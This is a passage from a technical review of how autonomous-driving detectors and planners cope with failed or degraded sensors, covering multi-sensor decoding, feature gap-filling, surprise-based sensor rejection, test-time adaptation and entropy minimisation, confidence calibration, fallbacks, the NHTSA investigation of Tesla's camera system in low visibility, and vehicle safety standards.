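Here mAP is between 0 and 1, and the $e_k$ are the average errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes (such as whether a car is parked or moving). These errors cover only the objects the detector found. A detector that misses half the objects but describes the rest well keeps much of its NDS, so mAP alone is a better guide to missed objects.

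MEFormer, a detector built by Cha and colleagues, is trained with modality-agnostic decoding, in which one decoder searches for objects three times, using features from lidar and the cameras together, from lidar alone and from the cameras alone. Each search has its own loss against the true boxes, and training minimises the sum of the three, so the decoder has to learn to estimate distance from images as well. On the road, it can search with whichever sensors are working.

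| Detector | NDS, both sensors | NDS, lidar only | NDS, cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 66.5 | 1.3 |
| CMT | 72.9 | 68.1 | 44.7 |
| CMT, trained on one sensor | – | 68.6 | 46.0 |
| MEFormer | 73.9 | 69.5 | 48.0 |

MEFormer extends the detector CMT. When CMT lost its lidar input, it did slightly worse than a version trained without lidar. MEFormer did better than both single-sensor versions, and its score with both sensors also improved, so preparing it for sensor failure didn't make normal detection worse. However, it still scored 26 points lower without lidar than with both sensors.

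MEFormer also performed fairly well with degraded sensors. When Cha and colleagues cut the lidar from 32 beams to 4, its mAP fell from 71.5 to 55.9 (out of 100). In Yang's thesis, UniBEV's mAP fell from 64.2 to 43.1 with 8 beams, even after days of retraining on camera pseudo-labels. The detectors differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough. CMT scored 54.9 with 4 beams, which suggests that most of MEFormer's advantage over UniBEV comes from the design it shares with CMT rather than from modality-agnostic decoding. Choosing a more robust detector may help more than adapting a less robust one.

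### Filling gaps from recent frames

MEFormer's training assumes that at least one sensor still works. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, also deal with moments when both drop out. They freeze an existing detector and attach a separate module, which they train before deployment on complete recordings. The module keeps each sensor's features from the last six frames. When a sensor delivers nothing, the module estimates how its features have changed since the previous frame and adds the change:

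$$\hat{F}_t = F_{t-1} + \Delta(F_{t-1}, \dots, F_{t-6})$$

Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted features $\hat{F}_t$ and the real ones. A second part of the module predicts a variance for each location in the feature map. The two sensors' features then help correct each other, with less weight on locations with high variance.

In the tests, each sensor independently lost 10%, 30% or 50% of its frames at random. At 50%, both sensors were missing in about a quarter of the frames.

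| Detector | mAP, no frames lost | mAP, half lost | mAP, half lost, with ModalPatch | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.5 | 46.3 | 38% |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 27.7 | 31.4 | 9% |
| CMT | 70.1 | 27.2 | 44.2 | 40% |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 27.9 | 44.1 | 37% |

Three of the four detectors recovered well over a third of the lost mAP with their weights unchanged. The extra computation lowered the average speed only slightly, from 5.3 to 4.9 frames per second.

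MEFormer's fall to 27.9 probably exaggerates how poorly it was prepared for missing sensors. Li and colleagues filled missing inputs with zeros in every detector except UniBEV, although MEFormer can detect objects with one sensor alone. It would have had both sensors in a quarter of the frames, only lidar in a quarter, only cameras in a quarter, and neither in a quarter. Averaging the mAP that Cha and colleagues report for these cases gives $(71.5 + 63.6 + 42.5 + 0)/4 \approx 44.4$, about what ModalPatch achieved. The estimate is rough because mAP doesn't average neatly over frames, but switching MEFormer to the mode that matches the available sensors might have given most of ModalPatch's gain.

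The way a test handles a missing input can greatly affect a model's score. With cameras only and no lost frames, CMT's mAP was 38.3 in Cha and colleagues' test and 0.3 in the ModalPatch test. Replacing the missing input with zeros may explain the gap, or the two groups may have used differently trained versions of CMT.

ModalPatch suits short gaps. If a sensor loses half its frames at random, a gap lasts two frames on average, and the chance that all six stored frames are predictions is only 1 in 64. If a camera failed permanently, the memory would soon contain only the module's own predictions, and errors could build up even though the weights stayed fixed. Mud on a lens would not trigger a prediction, because frames would still arrive, and the module would store the muddy features as if they were good.

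### Rejecting sensors that surprise the model

A car that keeps its weights fixed can also ignore a degraded sensor, if it can work out which one to ignore. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, do this with a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will develop. At each step, the model computes two sets of probabilities for the current state $z_t$. The prior $p$ uses only the model's memory $h_t$ of what came before, and the posterior $q$ also uses the new sensor data $x_t$. Surprise is the divergence between them:

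$$S = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

Suppose the prior gives a clear road a probability of 0.9 and a blocked road 0.1. If the lidar data change these to 0.88 and 0.12, the surprise is about 0.002. If glare in the camera changes them to 0.2 and 0.8, the surprise is about 1.36.

The method first measures surprise with each sensor alone and ranks the sensors. It then switches them off one after another, starting with the most surprising, and measures surprise again each time. The car acts on the combination with the lowest surprise. With seven sensors this takes 14 measurements, while trying every combination would take 127. Zollicoffer and colleagues hide random sensors during training so that a missing sensor does not raise surprise on its own.

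The closed-loop tests in CARLA covered a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. Up to five sensors failed at once, through random noise, glare, unstable brightness or delay. In the plotted results, the method usually scored higher than the same kind of model without rejection, and the gap tended to widen as more sensors failed. Under Gaussian noise, the method did about as well as an agent trained on that noise.

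The test conditions were easier than real driving, though, because at least one sensor always stayed intact and several of the "sensors" were overhead maps of the road, other vehicles and traffic signals, drawn by the simulator. A real car would have to infer these maps from its cameras and lidar, so a dirty lens could corrupt both the camera image and the maps.

Surprise also can't distinguish a faulty sensor from an unexpected event. If a van has just pulled out and only the camera shows it, the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 are correct, and the method could switch off the one sensor that detected the van. Conversely, a camera that repeats an old image may cause little surprise if the model predicts an unchanged scene. All the agents performed worse when their sensor data lagged.

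### Stored failures and temporary weights

*DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between fixed weights and TTA. The car changes some weights while driving, but it learns from stored cases with true labels and discards the changes after each scene.

The base model is a vision-language-action model, which takes in an image and text and outputs driving actions, here a planned path. Before deployment, Xing and colleagues run it on training scenes and build a memory of the scenes where it scores below 0.5 on a version of PDMS that ranges from 0 to 1. Each stored case includes the model's internal features, the path an expert drove and the correct scores for the model's candidate paths. The standard memory has about 4,000 cases.

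On the road, a second network describes the layout of the road and the positions of other road users. If a stored case has a cosine similarity to the current scene above 0.9, the car trains two sets of low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the layers that plan the path. One set learns from cases with similar roads and the other from cases with similar traffic. After three training steps, the car uses the first set to check whether a path stays on the road and the second to estimate the risk of collision. If it finds no similar case, it drives with the base model.

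On NAVSIM, this raised PDMS from 91.0 to 92.3, and to 94.1 with 10,000 cases, including synthetic ones. Training adapters on the failures in advance, without choosing cases for each scene, gave only 91.2. The choice of cases matters, since lowering the similarity threshold to 0.7 reduced PDMS to 90.4 in a version that matched only the road layout. Raising it to 0.99 gave 89.4, which is hard to explain because the car then hardly ever adapts and should score about the same as the base model.

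No sensor failed in these tests. The search for similar cases relies on the front camera, so dirt on that lens could make it return the wrong cases. If it returned none, the car would at least be driving with the model that the company tested.

### Slowing down or stopping

When a sensor fails badly, the safest response may be to drive differently. The Waymo car with the branch on its camera went back to its depot, and other cars might slow down, pull over or hand control to a driver.

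Sima and colleagues compared Centaur, which updates the planner to reduce its uncertainty about direction, with a simple fallback of this kind. From the planner's 8,192 paths, they kept the 20 with the highest average PDMS as safe paths. When uncertainty rose above a threshold, the fallback replaced the planned path with the closest safe one. The score for avoiding collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 97.8 to 99.5. But the progress score fell from 86.5 to 8.2, and PDMS fell from 90.3 to 64.2. Under the PDMS formula, a car that stood still and got full marks for everything except progress would score 58.

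Sima and colleagues blame the cautious fallback paths, but these can't be the whole explanation. Their figures on how well the uncertainty measure detects failures imply that it flagged about 30% of frames. Even if the car had made no progress in those frames, the average would have been about 60. For the average to fall to 8.2, the fallback would have had to take over in roughly 90% of frames. Sima and colleagues write in the supplement that the fallback runs only on flagged frames, and they don't give a reason for such a large drop.

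The detection figures conflict with the main results in another way. They imply that the unadapted planner scored zero on 15.6% of frames, which would limit its average PDMS to 84.4, but the reported average is 90.3. Perhaps the two tests used different settings. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 8.2 figure is not a reliable estimate of how much a fallback reduces performance.

The sensors were also working in this test, so most interventions were unnecessary, and the progress lost to them counts fully against the fallback. A car with a blinded camera should make less progress. Stopping can itself be dangerous, especially in a motorway lane, but NAVSIM scores would barely reflect that danger because the benchmark simulates only a few seconds and penalises only collisions that are the car's fault.

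Hand-written rules can also correct the plan without changing the weights. UniAD includes a step that adjusts its path to reduce a penalty for unsafe behaviour, such as driving into predicted obstacles. In Sima and colleagues' tests, this step lowered UniAD's PDMS from 83.4 to 75.2 and worsened its collision score. Such rules depend on the model's perception, so they would probably do even worse with a degraded camera.

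### Noticing that the cameras can't see

A fallback helps only if the car notices the failure in time. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to watch the road. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and this stage is often the last before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

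Tesla's software has a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver. When it opened the analysis, NHTSA (2026) wrote that it would assess whether the alert leaves the driver enough time to respond. In the crashes the agency had already reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to findings quoted by Jalopnik. The software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

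Just Auto reported that NHTSA had reports of nine possibly related incidents, including one fatal crash and two that caused injuries, and was examining six more. Tesla has updated the detection system, but its own analysis indicated that the update might have affected only three of the nine. NHTSA also thinks Tesla may have under-reported such crashes because of limits in its data.

The investigation has not concluded. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for more information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after another crash in October, describes the analysis as still under way.

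These crashes show that a plan to "detect the failure and hand over" can fail because the car doesn't detect the failure, at least when it can check its cameras only by their own images. A car with radar or lidar can also compare sensors to find cases where one detects a vehicle and another doesn't. The crashes don't show that adaptation would have done better.

TTA methods that update on every frame have the advantage of not needing to detect a failure first. But entropy minimisation could make a fallback less reliable, because it lowers the model's uncertainty, and high uncertainty triggered the fallback in Sima and colleagues' comparison. If the model became more confident without becoming more accurate, the car would be less likely to stop when it should.

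### Testing and approving a model that changes

Safety standards are another reason to keep the weights fixed. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities fall short, for example when a low sun dazzles a camera. Developers have to look for the conditions that cause such hazards, test the system in them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for a structured safety argument backed by evidence, including evidence about training data and tests. If the weights change on the road, much of that evidence describes a model the car is no longer using.

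Adapting the weights while driving may also be hard to reconcile with UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere. It requires carmakers to identify each version of the software in approved systems, keep data for checking its integrity, and assess whether an update affects the approval. A car that adjusted 30,000 parameters ten times a second would create ten unassessed versions every second. The drafters presumably had manufacturers' releases in mind, so it is unclear how an authority would treat changes that a car makes by itself.

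In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. An investigator would want to know which weights the car was using when it crashed. Recording them seems manageable for small updates, since 30,000 parameters take up only about 120 kilobytes at 32-bit precision and a car could store them regularly.

The standards are a stronger objection to some kinds of adaptation than to others. If a car starts each scene from the approved weights, as in DriveVLA-M0, a tester can treat the update rule, memory and model as one fixed program and test it scene by scene. With continual adaptation, the car's behaviour may depend on everything it has encountered since the last reset, so short tests could miss a problem that takes an hour of rain to develop. ModalPatch has a milder version of this problem because it also carries stored features from frame to frame.

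### Failures that nobody foresaw

Defenders of adaptation reply that engineers can only prepare for failures they have thought of. A side experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues supports this. In it, the CARLA agent had one sensor and could reject an image and rely on its world model's prediction instead. The researchers compared two ways of deciding when to reject an image: a classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise, using 200,000 images with and without it, and surprise, which needs no examples of noise. The table gives the average driving scores on the four-lane road with 75% of the images corrupted.

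| Corruption | Noise classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked regions | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringing | −188 | 106 |
| Unstable brightness | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier did much better on the noise it had trained on and much worse on three of the four other corruptions. The scores varied a lot (±634 for the classifier on glare), but the reversal is large. The classifier also did well with blocked regions, which shows that training on one failure sometimes helps with another, though it would have been hard to predict which one.

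The same experiment also supports keeping the weights fixed, because the surprise method didn't change its weights either. A network can respond to something new without learning during the drive, as long as its designers included a general test for unusual inputs. A fallback is simpler still, since a car can pull over without knowing whether mud, glare or a cracked lens caused the problem.

Surprise gave steadier scores across the five corruptions, but its scores were well below the classifier's best. Rejecting an image or pulling over doesn't restore the lost information. If a car loses part of its view in a long tunnel and can't stop safely, it has to keep driving with what its sensors still deliver. Adaptation could be worth its risks in that case, provided the updates improve the model's view of the road within the first few seconds.

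## Does confidence identify correct outputs after a sensor fails?

Whether an update improves the model's outputs after a sensor fails depends on the training targets, which most adaptation methods choose using some form of confidence. Tent and Centaur train the model towards the outputs to which it already assigns the highest probability. EvoPSF ignores detections with a confidence of 0.5 or less, and RoboDriveVLM uses the most probable of three answers as its target. This works if the confident outputs are still mostly right after the fault, but a car can't check that without labels.

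### One update on three paths

Suppose a planner with a noisy camera gives three candidate paths probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first path serves as the pseudo-label, a gradient step of size 1 adds 0.5 to the first path's score and subtracts 0.3 from the second and 0.2 from the third. The table compares this step with an entropy step of the same size, and with the step that a true label would produce if the second path were correct.

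| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pseudo-label on path 1 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Entropy minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| True label on path 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The pseudo-label helps if the first path is right. But if the second path is right, the update has lowered its probability from 0.30 to 0.18, and the next update starts from a planner that is more confident in the wrong path. Entropy minimisation moves all three scores in the same directions as the pseudo-label, but by smaller amounts.

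On average, the pseudo-label step helps only if path 1 is right clearly more often than the planner estimates. One way to measure the effect is the log probability of the correct path, which supervised training is designed to raise. The step raises it by 0.31 when path 1 is right, and lowers it by 0.49 when path 2 is right or by 0.39 when path 3 is right. If the three paths are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, as the planner estimates, the average change is −0.07. Path 1 has to be right about 59% of the time for the average change to be zero. Smaller steps bring this threshold closer to the planner's estimate of 50%, but never below it.

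Sharpening therefore suits a model that has become underconfident, for example when noise halves all the scores without changing their order. If the model is already overconfident, the same update makes its probabilities worse. The update can also affect other frames quite differently, which this calculation leaves out.

### Outputs that are numbers

Many networks output positions directly, sometimes with a variance for each coordinate. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, train 3D object detectors in this way. For one coordinate with predicted mean $\mu$, predicted variance $\sigma^2$ and true value $y$, their loss is

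$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left((\mu - y)^2 e^{-u} + u\right), \qquad u = \ln \sigma^2$$

The same loss would suit a waypoint, one of the positions that make up a planned path. Without a label, the obvious pseudo-label is the model's own mean. Setting $y$ to the current value of $\mu$ and treating it as a constant gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = (\mu - y)\,e^{-u} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (\mu - y)^2 e^{-u}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

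Every step reduces the variance but does not correct the mean. Minimising the Gaussian's entropy gives the same two gradients, because the entropy is $u/2$ plus a constant.

Suppose a waypoint should be 2.0 metres to the left, and the model predicts 1.0 metre with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. After ten steps of size 1 on $u$, the standard deviation falls to about 4 centimetres, but the prediction is still 1.0 metre. With the true label, the loss would move the mean towards 2.0 metres and at first increase the variance, because the initial error is twice the standard deviation.

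In a real network the mean and the variance share layers, so an update that shrinks the variance can also move the mean, though nothing in the update directs the mean towards the correct value. Sima and colleagues tried this on TransFuser, a planner that outputs a single path. Training it during driving to lower its predicted uncertainty raised PDMS from 83.4 to 84.2, so the side effects, if anything, helped slightly. PDMS rose to 85.7 when they instead grouped many candidate paths by their distance from the predicted path and minimised the entropy over the groups. Both results come from a single training run with working sensors.

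### A second opinion

The predicted mean gets a useful gradient only if the target comes from something other than that same prediction. One common source is an altered view, such as a brighter or mirrored copy of the image. If the model predicts 1.0 metre from the original and 1.3 metres from the copy, training on the 0.3-metre difference pulls one prediction toward the other. That direction is probably right when the errors in the two views are unrelated. This may be true of some random noise, but not of a patch of mud that hides the same pedestrian in both views.

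A teacher model whose weights are a moving average of the student's smooths out the effects of recent updates. But it starts with the student's weights and receives the same damaged images, so it shares most of the student's mistakes. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, Han, Park and colleagues (2025) tested weak starting models. They used image networks trained without labels and assigned each picture to the category with the most similar average features. At the same entropy, these networks tended to have a higher loss than networks trained with labels, so low entropy was a poorer sign of a correct answer. Pseudo-labels from a teacher that received altered images were also less accurate. Neither entropy nor pseudo-labels improved the weak models when used for adaptation.

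Han and colleagues propose a method that relies less on the model's top prediction. It treats two images as similar if their top few predictions share any category, and as different only if longer lists of their top predictions share none. Another loss keeps the features close to those of the original model. The method also helped a network trained with labels, reducing its average error on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs in 1,000 categories, from 55.8% to 39.4%.

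Clustering the paths uses more of the model's existing output. Suppose, in the three-path example, that path 1 passes an obstacle on the right and paths 2 and 3 pass it on the left. Each side then totals 0.5, so the gradient of the cluster entropy is zero and the update no longer favours path 1. With slightly more probability on the left, the update would lower the probability of path 1, even though it is the top-ranked path. Grouping can therefore override an isolated mistake, but it can't help if a fault hides a car in the left lane and makes the model score every path on that side higher.

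### Mistakes that a whole batch shares

Wrong targets do the most damage when they agree with one another. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, show this for CLIP and similar models, which classify an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each category. They prove that if every sample in a batch ranks the same class $k^*$ first, the average probability of that class satisfies

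$$\bar{p}_{k^*} \geq e^{-\bar{H}}$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the mean entropy of the predictions. The proof is short. No probability in a prediction exceeds the largest one, so the entropy is at least $-\ln p_{\max}$, which means that $p_{\max} \geq e^{-H}$ for each sample. Because the exponential function is convex, the average of $e^{-H}$ over the batch is at least $e^{-\bar{H}}$.

When mean entropy is 1.03 nats (units of entropy with natural logarithms), as in the three-path example before the update, the shared class is guaranteed an average probability of only 0.36. At 0.1 nats, its average probability is at least 0.90. An entropy-minimization step on the scores raises the top score most, so the top-ranked class does not change as entropy falls.

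The result concerns how concentrated the predictions are, and concentrated predictions may all be correct. On a straight road, "forward" can be the right direction in every frame for a minute. Agreement across frames is therefore not a reliable sign of failure in driving, although it would be a warning sign in a shuffled set of photographs.

Corruption can cause a network to make the same mistake on many images by making their features more similar. In one of Kang and Guo's tests, heavy Gaussian noise raised the average cosine similarity between the features of different images from 0.79 to 0.92. When all the features point in nearly the same direction, the network predicts the class closest to that direction for almost every image.

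Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, found much the same process in medical images. A new scanner or stain shifts the features, and some tumour images cross the network's decision boundary into the region for normal tissue. The boundary stays fixed during adaptation, but entropy minimisation pulls these tumour images and the normal ones closer together. This draws more borderline images across the boundary, so the next update starts from even more skewed predictions.

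The first two rows below show a network trained on breast tissue images from one hospital and tested at two others. The third shows a general image classifier on photographs with artificial fog.

| Test | Class | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

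Before adaptation, the network labelled only 15% of all images from hospital 5 as tumours, so it must have labelled at least 70% of the tumour images as normal. Entropy minimisation then removed the remaining tumour labels. At hospital 4, it instead brought the predicted shares closer to the true ones. So entropy minimisation doesn't always amplify a bias, and the outcome seems to depend on how severe the bias is at the start.

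A network can also reduce its entropy without learning anything about the image. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such shortcuts, which are inflating all the scores and moving every prediction towards one dominant class. In the three-path example, doubling the logarithms of the probabilities and applying the softmax again changes them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The entropy drops from 1.03 to 0.85, although the planner has no new information about which path is right.

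### Three remedies

Nielen and colleagues' method, DSBR, corrects the skew by weighting the samples. It keeps a running estimate of how often the model predicts each class and divides each sample's entropy by the frequency of its predicted class. With the 85% and 15% split at hospital 5, an image the model classifies as a tumour counts nearly six times as much as one it classifies as normal. Across four medical datasets, DSBR raised average accuracy by 4.2 points on one type of network and 2.6 points on another, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 points for Tent.

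CAMA works on the average prediction. Before adapting, it estimates the mix of classes in the incoming data from the order in which the model ranks them, because heavy corruption distorts the ranks less than the probabilities. It then minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\bar{p}\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $B$ is the number of samples in the batch, $\bar{p}$ is their average prediction and $\pi$ is the estimated mix. The first term is ordinary entropy minimisation, and the second resists any drift towards a single class. On CIFAR-10-C, which has the same 15 corruptions as CIFAR-100-C but only ten categories, CAMA raised CLIP's accuracy from 61.2% to 79.5%, while Tent reached 62.0%. Aligning the average prediction without making individual predictions more confident gave only 65.4%. Confidence was therefore still a useful training signal once something prevented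 collapse.

ZeroSiam discourages the shortcuts by adding a small linear layer just before the classifier. The network computes its output with and without this layer. Training minimises the entropy of the output with the layer and penalises the difference between the two outputs. The layer can easily learn a shortcut, but doing so makes the outputs differ and increases the penalty. In tests where the images arrived sorted by category, average accuracy over five networks was 29.0% without adaptation, 30.9% with Tent and 52.9% with ZeroSiam. Tent and ZeroSiam each took 193 seconds to process 50,000 images.

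Chen and colleagues also adapted a network to images of pure random noise before testing it in fog. The noise is a rough stand-in for a camera that temporarily sends nothing useful. After this exposure, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 27.2% with CETA, another entropy-based method, but stayed at about 72% with ZeroSiam.

None of these three tests involved driving, and two of the remedies could have trouble with consecutive frames from one road. When the images arrived sorted by category, DSBR with its default memory scored 42.2% on one network, less than Tent's 53.0%. A longer memory raised DSBR's score to 56.2%. CAMA needs a buffer of stored samples when classes are strongly correlated in time. Its estimate of the class mix also stays fixed after the first few batches, so if a car left a city for a motorway, the loss might still favour the pedestrian class even with no pedestrians present.

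### How wrong targets can still help

The CLIP results don't fit the simple rule that most of the targets have to be right. The table gives percentage accuracy at the highest severity. The digital corruptions include pixelation and image compression.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, unadapted | CIFAR-10-C, Tent | CIFAR-100-C, unadapted | CIFAR-100-C, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
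| Blur | 63.6 | 65.5 | 38.4 | 41.9 |
| Weather | 76.5 | 84.8 | 49.2 | 51.7 |
| Digital | 55.8 | 64.3 | 30.0 | 42.7 |

Whether Tent improves accuracy seems to depend at least as much on what the wrong predictions have in common as on how many there are. Under digital corruption on CIFAR-100-C, only 30% of the top predictions were right before adaptation, yet Tent raised accuracy by almost 13 points. Under noise on CIFAR-10-C, 45% were right, but Tent lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Noise also made the features more alike than any other corruption did.

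A stress test of ZeroSiam and competing methods supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues adapted networks using only the images that the unadapted network had misclassified, then tested them on the full set. Tent lowered average accuracy from 29.0% to 21.7%. On one network, ViT-Base, Tent raised accuracy under digital corruption from 41.7% to 52.0% but lowered it under noise from 8.1% to 0.2%. ZeroSiam averaged 52.0%, almost the same as when it adapted on all the images.

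A likely explanation is that wrong answers scattered over many categories partly cancel out, while the updates still make the features more distinct. This is less reassuring for a car than for a photo classifier with 1,000 categories, where errors can scatter widely. A planner that chooses among five directions has only a few possible wrong answers, and a detector that decides whether a patch of road is empty can be wrong about a pedestrian only by calling the patch empty.

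### Confidence in a driving planner

Sima and colleagues tested whether uncertainty identifies bad plans. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path scored a PDMS of zero, and flagged it if the entropy over the five directions was above 0.8, half the maximum. This rule caught 62.8% of the failing frames and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly. Flagging no frames would have classified 84.4% correctly, because only 15.6% failed.

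For 100 frames, these rates imply the following:

| | Failing | Not failing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as uncertain | 9.8 | 20.6 | 30.4 |
| Not flagged | 5.8 | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| Total | 15.6 | 84.4 | 100 |

The comparison with flagging nothing is a little unfair to the method, since overall accuracy treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad. The rates within each row are more informative. About 32% of the uncertain frames failed, against 8% of the confident ones, so confidence does contain information about which plans are good. But about two thirds of the alarms were false, and more than a third of the failures came with no alarm. (All these figures carry some doubt, because the failure rate conflicts with the planner's average PDMS.)

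Some of the false alarms probably occur when the planner is right to be uncertain. At a junction or behind a parked van, two directions can both be safe, and a good planner should divide its probability between them. Training it to favour one does no harm in these cases. Grouping paths by direction was only slightly better at finding failures than plain entropy over the 100 candidate paths, which caught 61.7% of them.

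Most of the benefit of adaptation seems to come from uncertain frames. The semantic-entropy variant of Centaur gained 1.5 points of PDMS when it adapted on every frame and 1.0 point when it adapted only on uncertain ones.

Adaptation has the least effect on confident mistakes, because their entropy is already low and the loss can reduce it only slightly. In one scene, Centaur raised the predicted drivable-area scores of two sharp left turns but kept a confident first choice that scored poorly. A single update can't repair such a mistake, though it does little further damage.

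No sensor had failed in any of these frames. A fault could lower confidence in more of the bad plans, which would improve the detection rate, or it could cause more high-confidence mistakes.

### Faults that blur and faults that reorder

Mild fog or a dimmer image weakens the signal across much of the frame. The model's scores are then likely to move closer together but mostly keep their order, which suits entropy minimisation. Heavy noise is more likely to change which answer scores highest, because it can make unrelated scenes look alike. An opaque blockage can hide an object completely, so that the model confidently predicts empty road.

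The type of fault alone doesn't determine whether confidence identifies correct outputs. Fog caused one classifier to predict "geyser" indiscriminately, but Tent improved CLIP under the weather corruptions, which include fog. On UniAD, perception entropy alone recovered a little of the performance lost to heavy noise, so noise doesn't always lead to collapse, at least within scenes of about 20 seconds.

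Beemelmanns and colleagues measured how far the confidence of 3D detectors can be trusted under corruption. They sorted the detections into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence $\bar{s}_b$ with the share of its detections that were correct, $\pi_b$:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,|\bar{s}_b - \pi_b|$$

where $w_b$ is the share of all detections in the bin. If detections with an average confidence of 0.8 are correct 60% of the time, their bin has a gap of 20 percentage points. The table gives the average error for a camera detector and a lidar detector on clean nuScenes data and under ten types of corruption.

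| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Clean, recalibrated | Corrupted, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8.6% | 13.0% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Lidar | 15.5% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 7.1% |

The recalibrated columns use a correction fitted for each class on clean data. It still helps under corruption, but the remaining error is more than twice as large as on clean data for the camera and almost four times as large for lidar. Such a correction also changes only the confidence scores. If it never reverses the order of two scores, it can't return a correct detection to first place within its class.

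The error measure doesn't show whether the detectors are overconfident or underconfident. In the clean-data example that Beemelmanns and colleagues plot, the lidar detector is already overconfident. If corruption makes it more so, entropy minimisation will make its confidence values even less reliable, because the method raises confidence further. Entropy minimisation could still improve the features, as it did for some of the image classifiers.

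Beemelmanns and colleagues add a second signal that measures how closely a detection's features resemble those of correct detections in training. Using it to adjust the confidence reduced the error under corruption only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.2% for the camera and from 7.1% to 6.9% for lidar. The error fell more, from 5.1% to 3.6%, when they trained a camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. This signal could help select the frames a car learns from, but the gains under corruption are too small to make confidence a reliable way to identify correct detections.

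*Calib3D* (2024) reports similar problems in networks that assign a category to every lidar point. Fog, wet ground, snow and motion blur all increased calibration error considerably, and missing beams and crosstalk between sensors also exposed weaknesses. Even on uncorrupted data, accuracy fell with distance, but confidence did not fall enough to match. Losing beams probably makes this worse because distant objects already have the fewest points.

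Sensor misalignment is the clearest case in which a detector's outputs can shift without becoming less confident. If a lidar has turned by 3 degrees on its mount, its points are still sharp, but distant objects appear well to one side, as they do with a heading error. *FlowCalib* (2026) compared such an error in the lidar with an opposite error in the camera that misaligned the two sensors by the same amount, and the lidar error harmed detection more. Smaller errors do less harm. In *MambaFusion* (2026), a camera rotation of half a degree, which the paper treats as realistic for cars in use, left a camera-lidar detector with 96.7% of its clean performance, even without a module that realigns the features. The losses grew as the rotation increased to 2 degrees.

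Software could try to correct the camera-LiDAR alignment and apply only high-confidence corrections. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tested this with artificial drift. A version that matched edges in a single frame failed even when the drift was mild. A version that used evidence from several frames did better. It detected severe rotations, and its confidence scores roughly ranked the corrections, but the results didn't establish a safe rule for deciding which ones to apply.

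## Can repeated updates be kept from drifting?

In continual adaptation, a wrong correction does more harm because the next one starts from it, so small errors can add up.

Suppose a planner has two options and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.52. Let $d$ be the gap between the two scores and $p$ the probability of the leading option. If entropy minimisation acts directly on the scores, a step of size $\eta$ changes the gap to

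$$d_{\text{new}} = d\,\big(1 + 2\eta\,p(1-p)\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, the gap at first grows by almost half at each step. One step raises the probability of the wrong option only from 0.52 to 0.53, but ten steps on the same frame raise it to about 0.92. Real methods take much smaller steps and change shared weights instead of scores, so the growth is slower and less regular.

### Why driving is a hard case

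Errors in pseudo-labels partly cancel out when they are unrelated, but a car's frames arrive a fraction of a second apart and show the same van through the same dirt on the sensor, so the model tends to repeat its mistake. The car also can't wait to collect a large batch, and each update changes the model that produces the next pseudo-label, so errors can carry forward.

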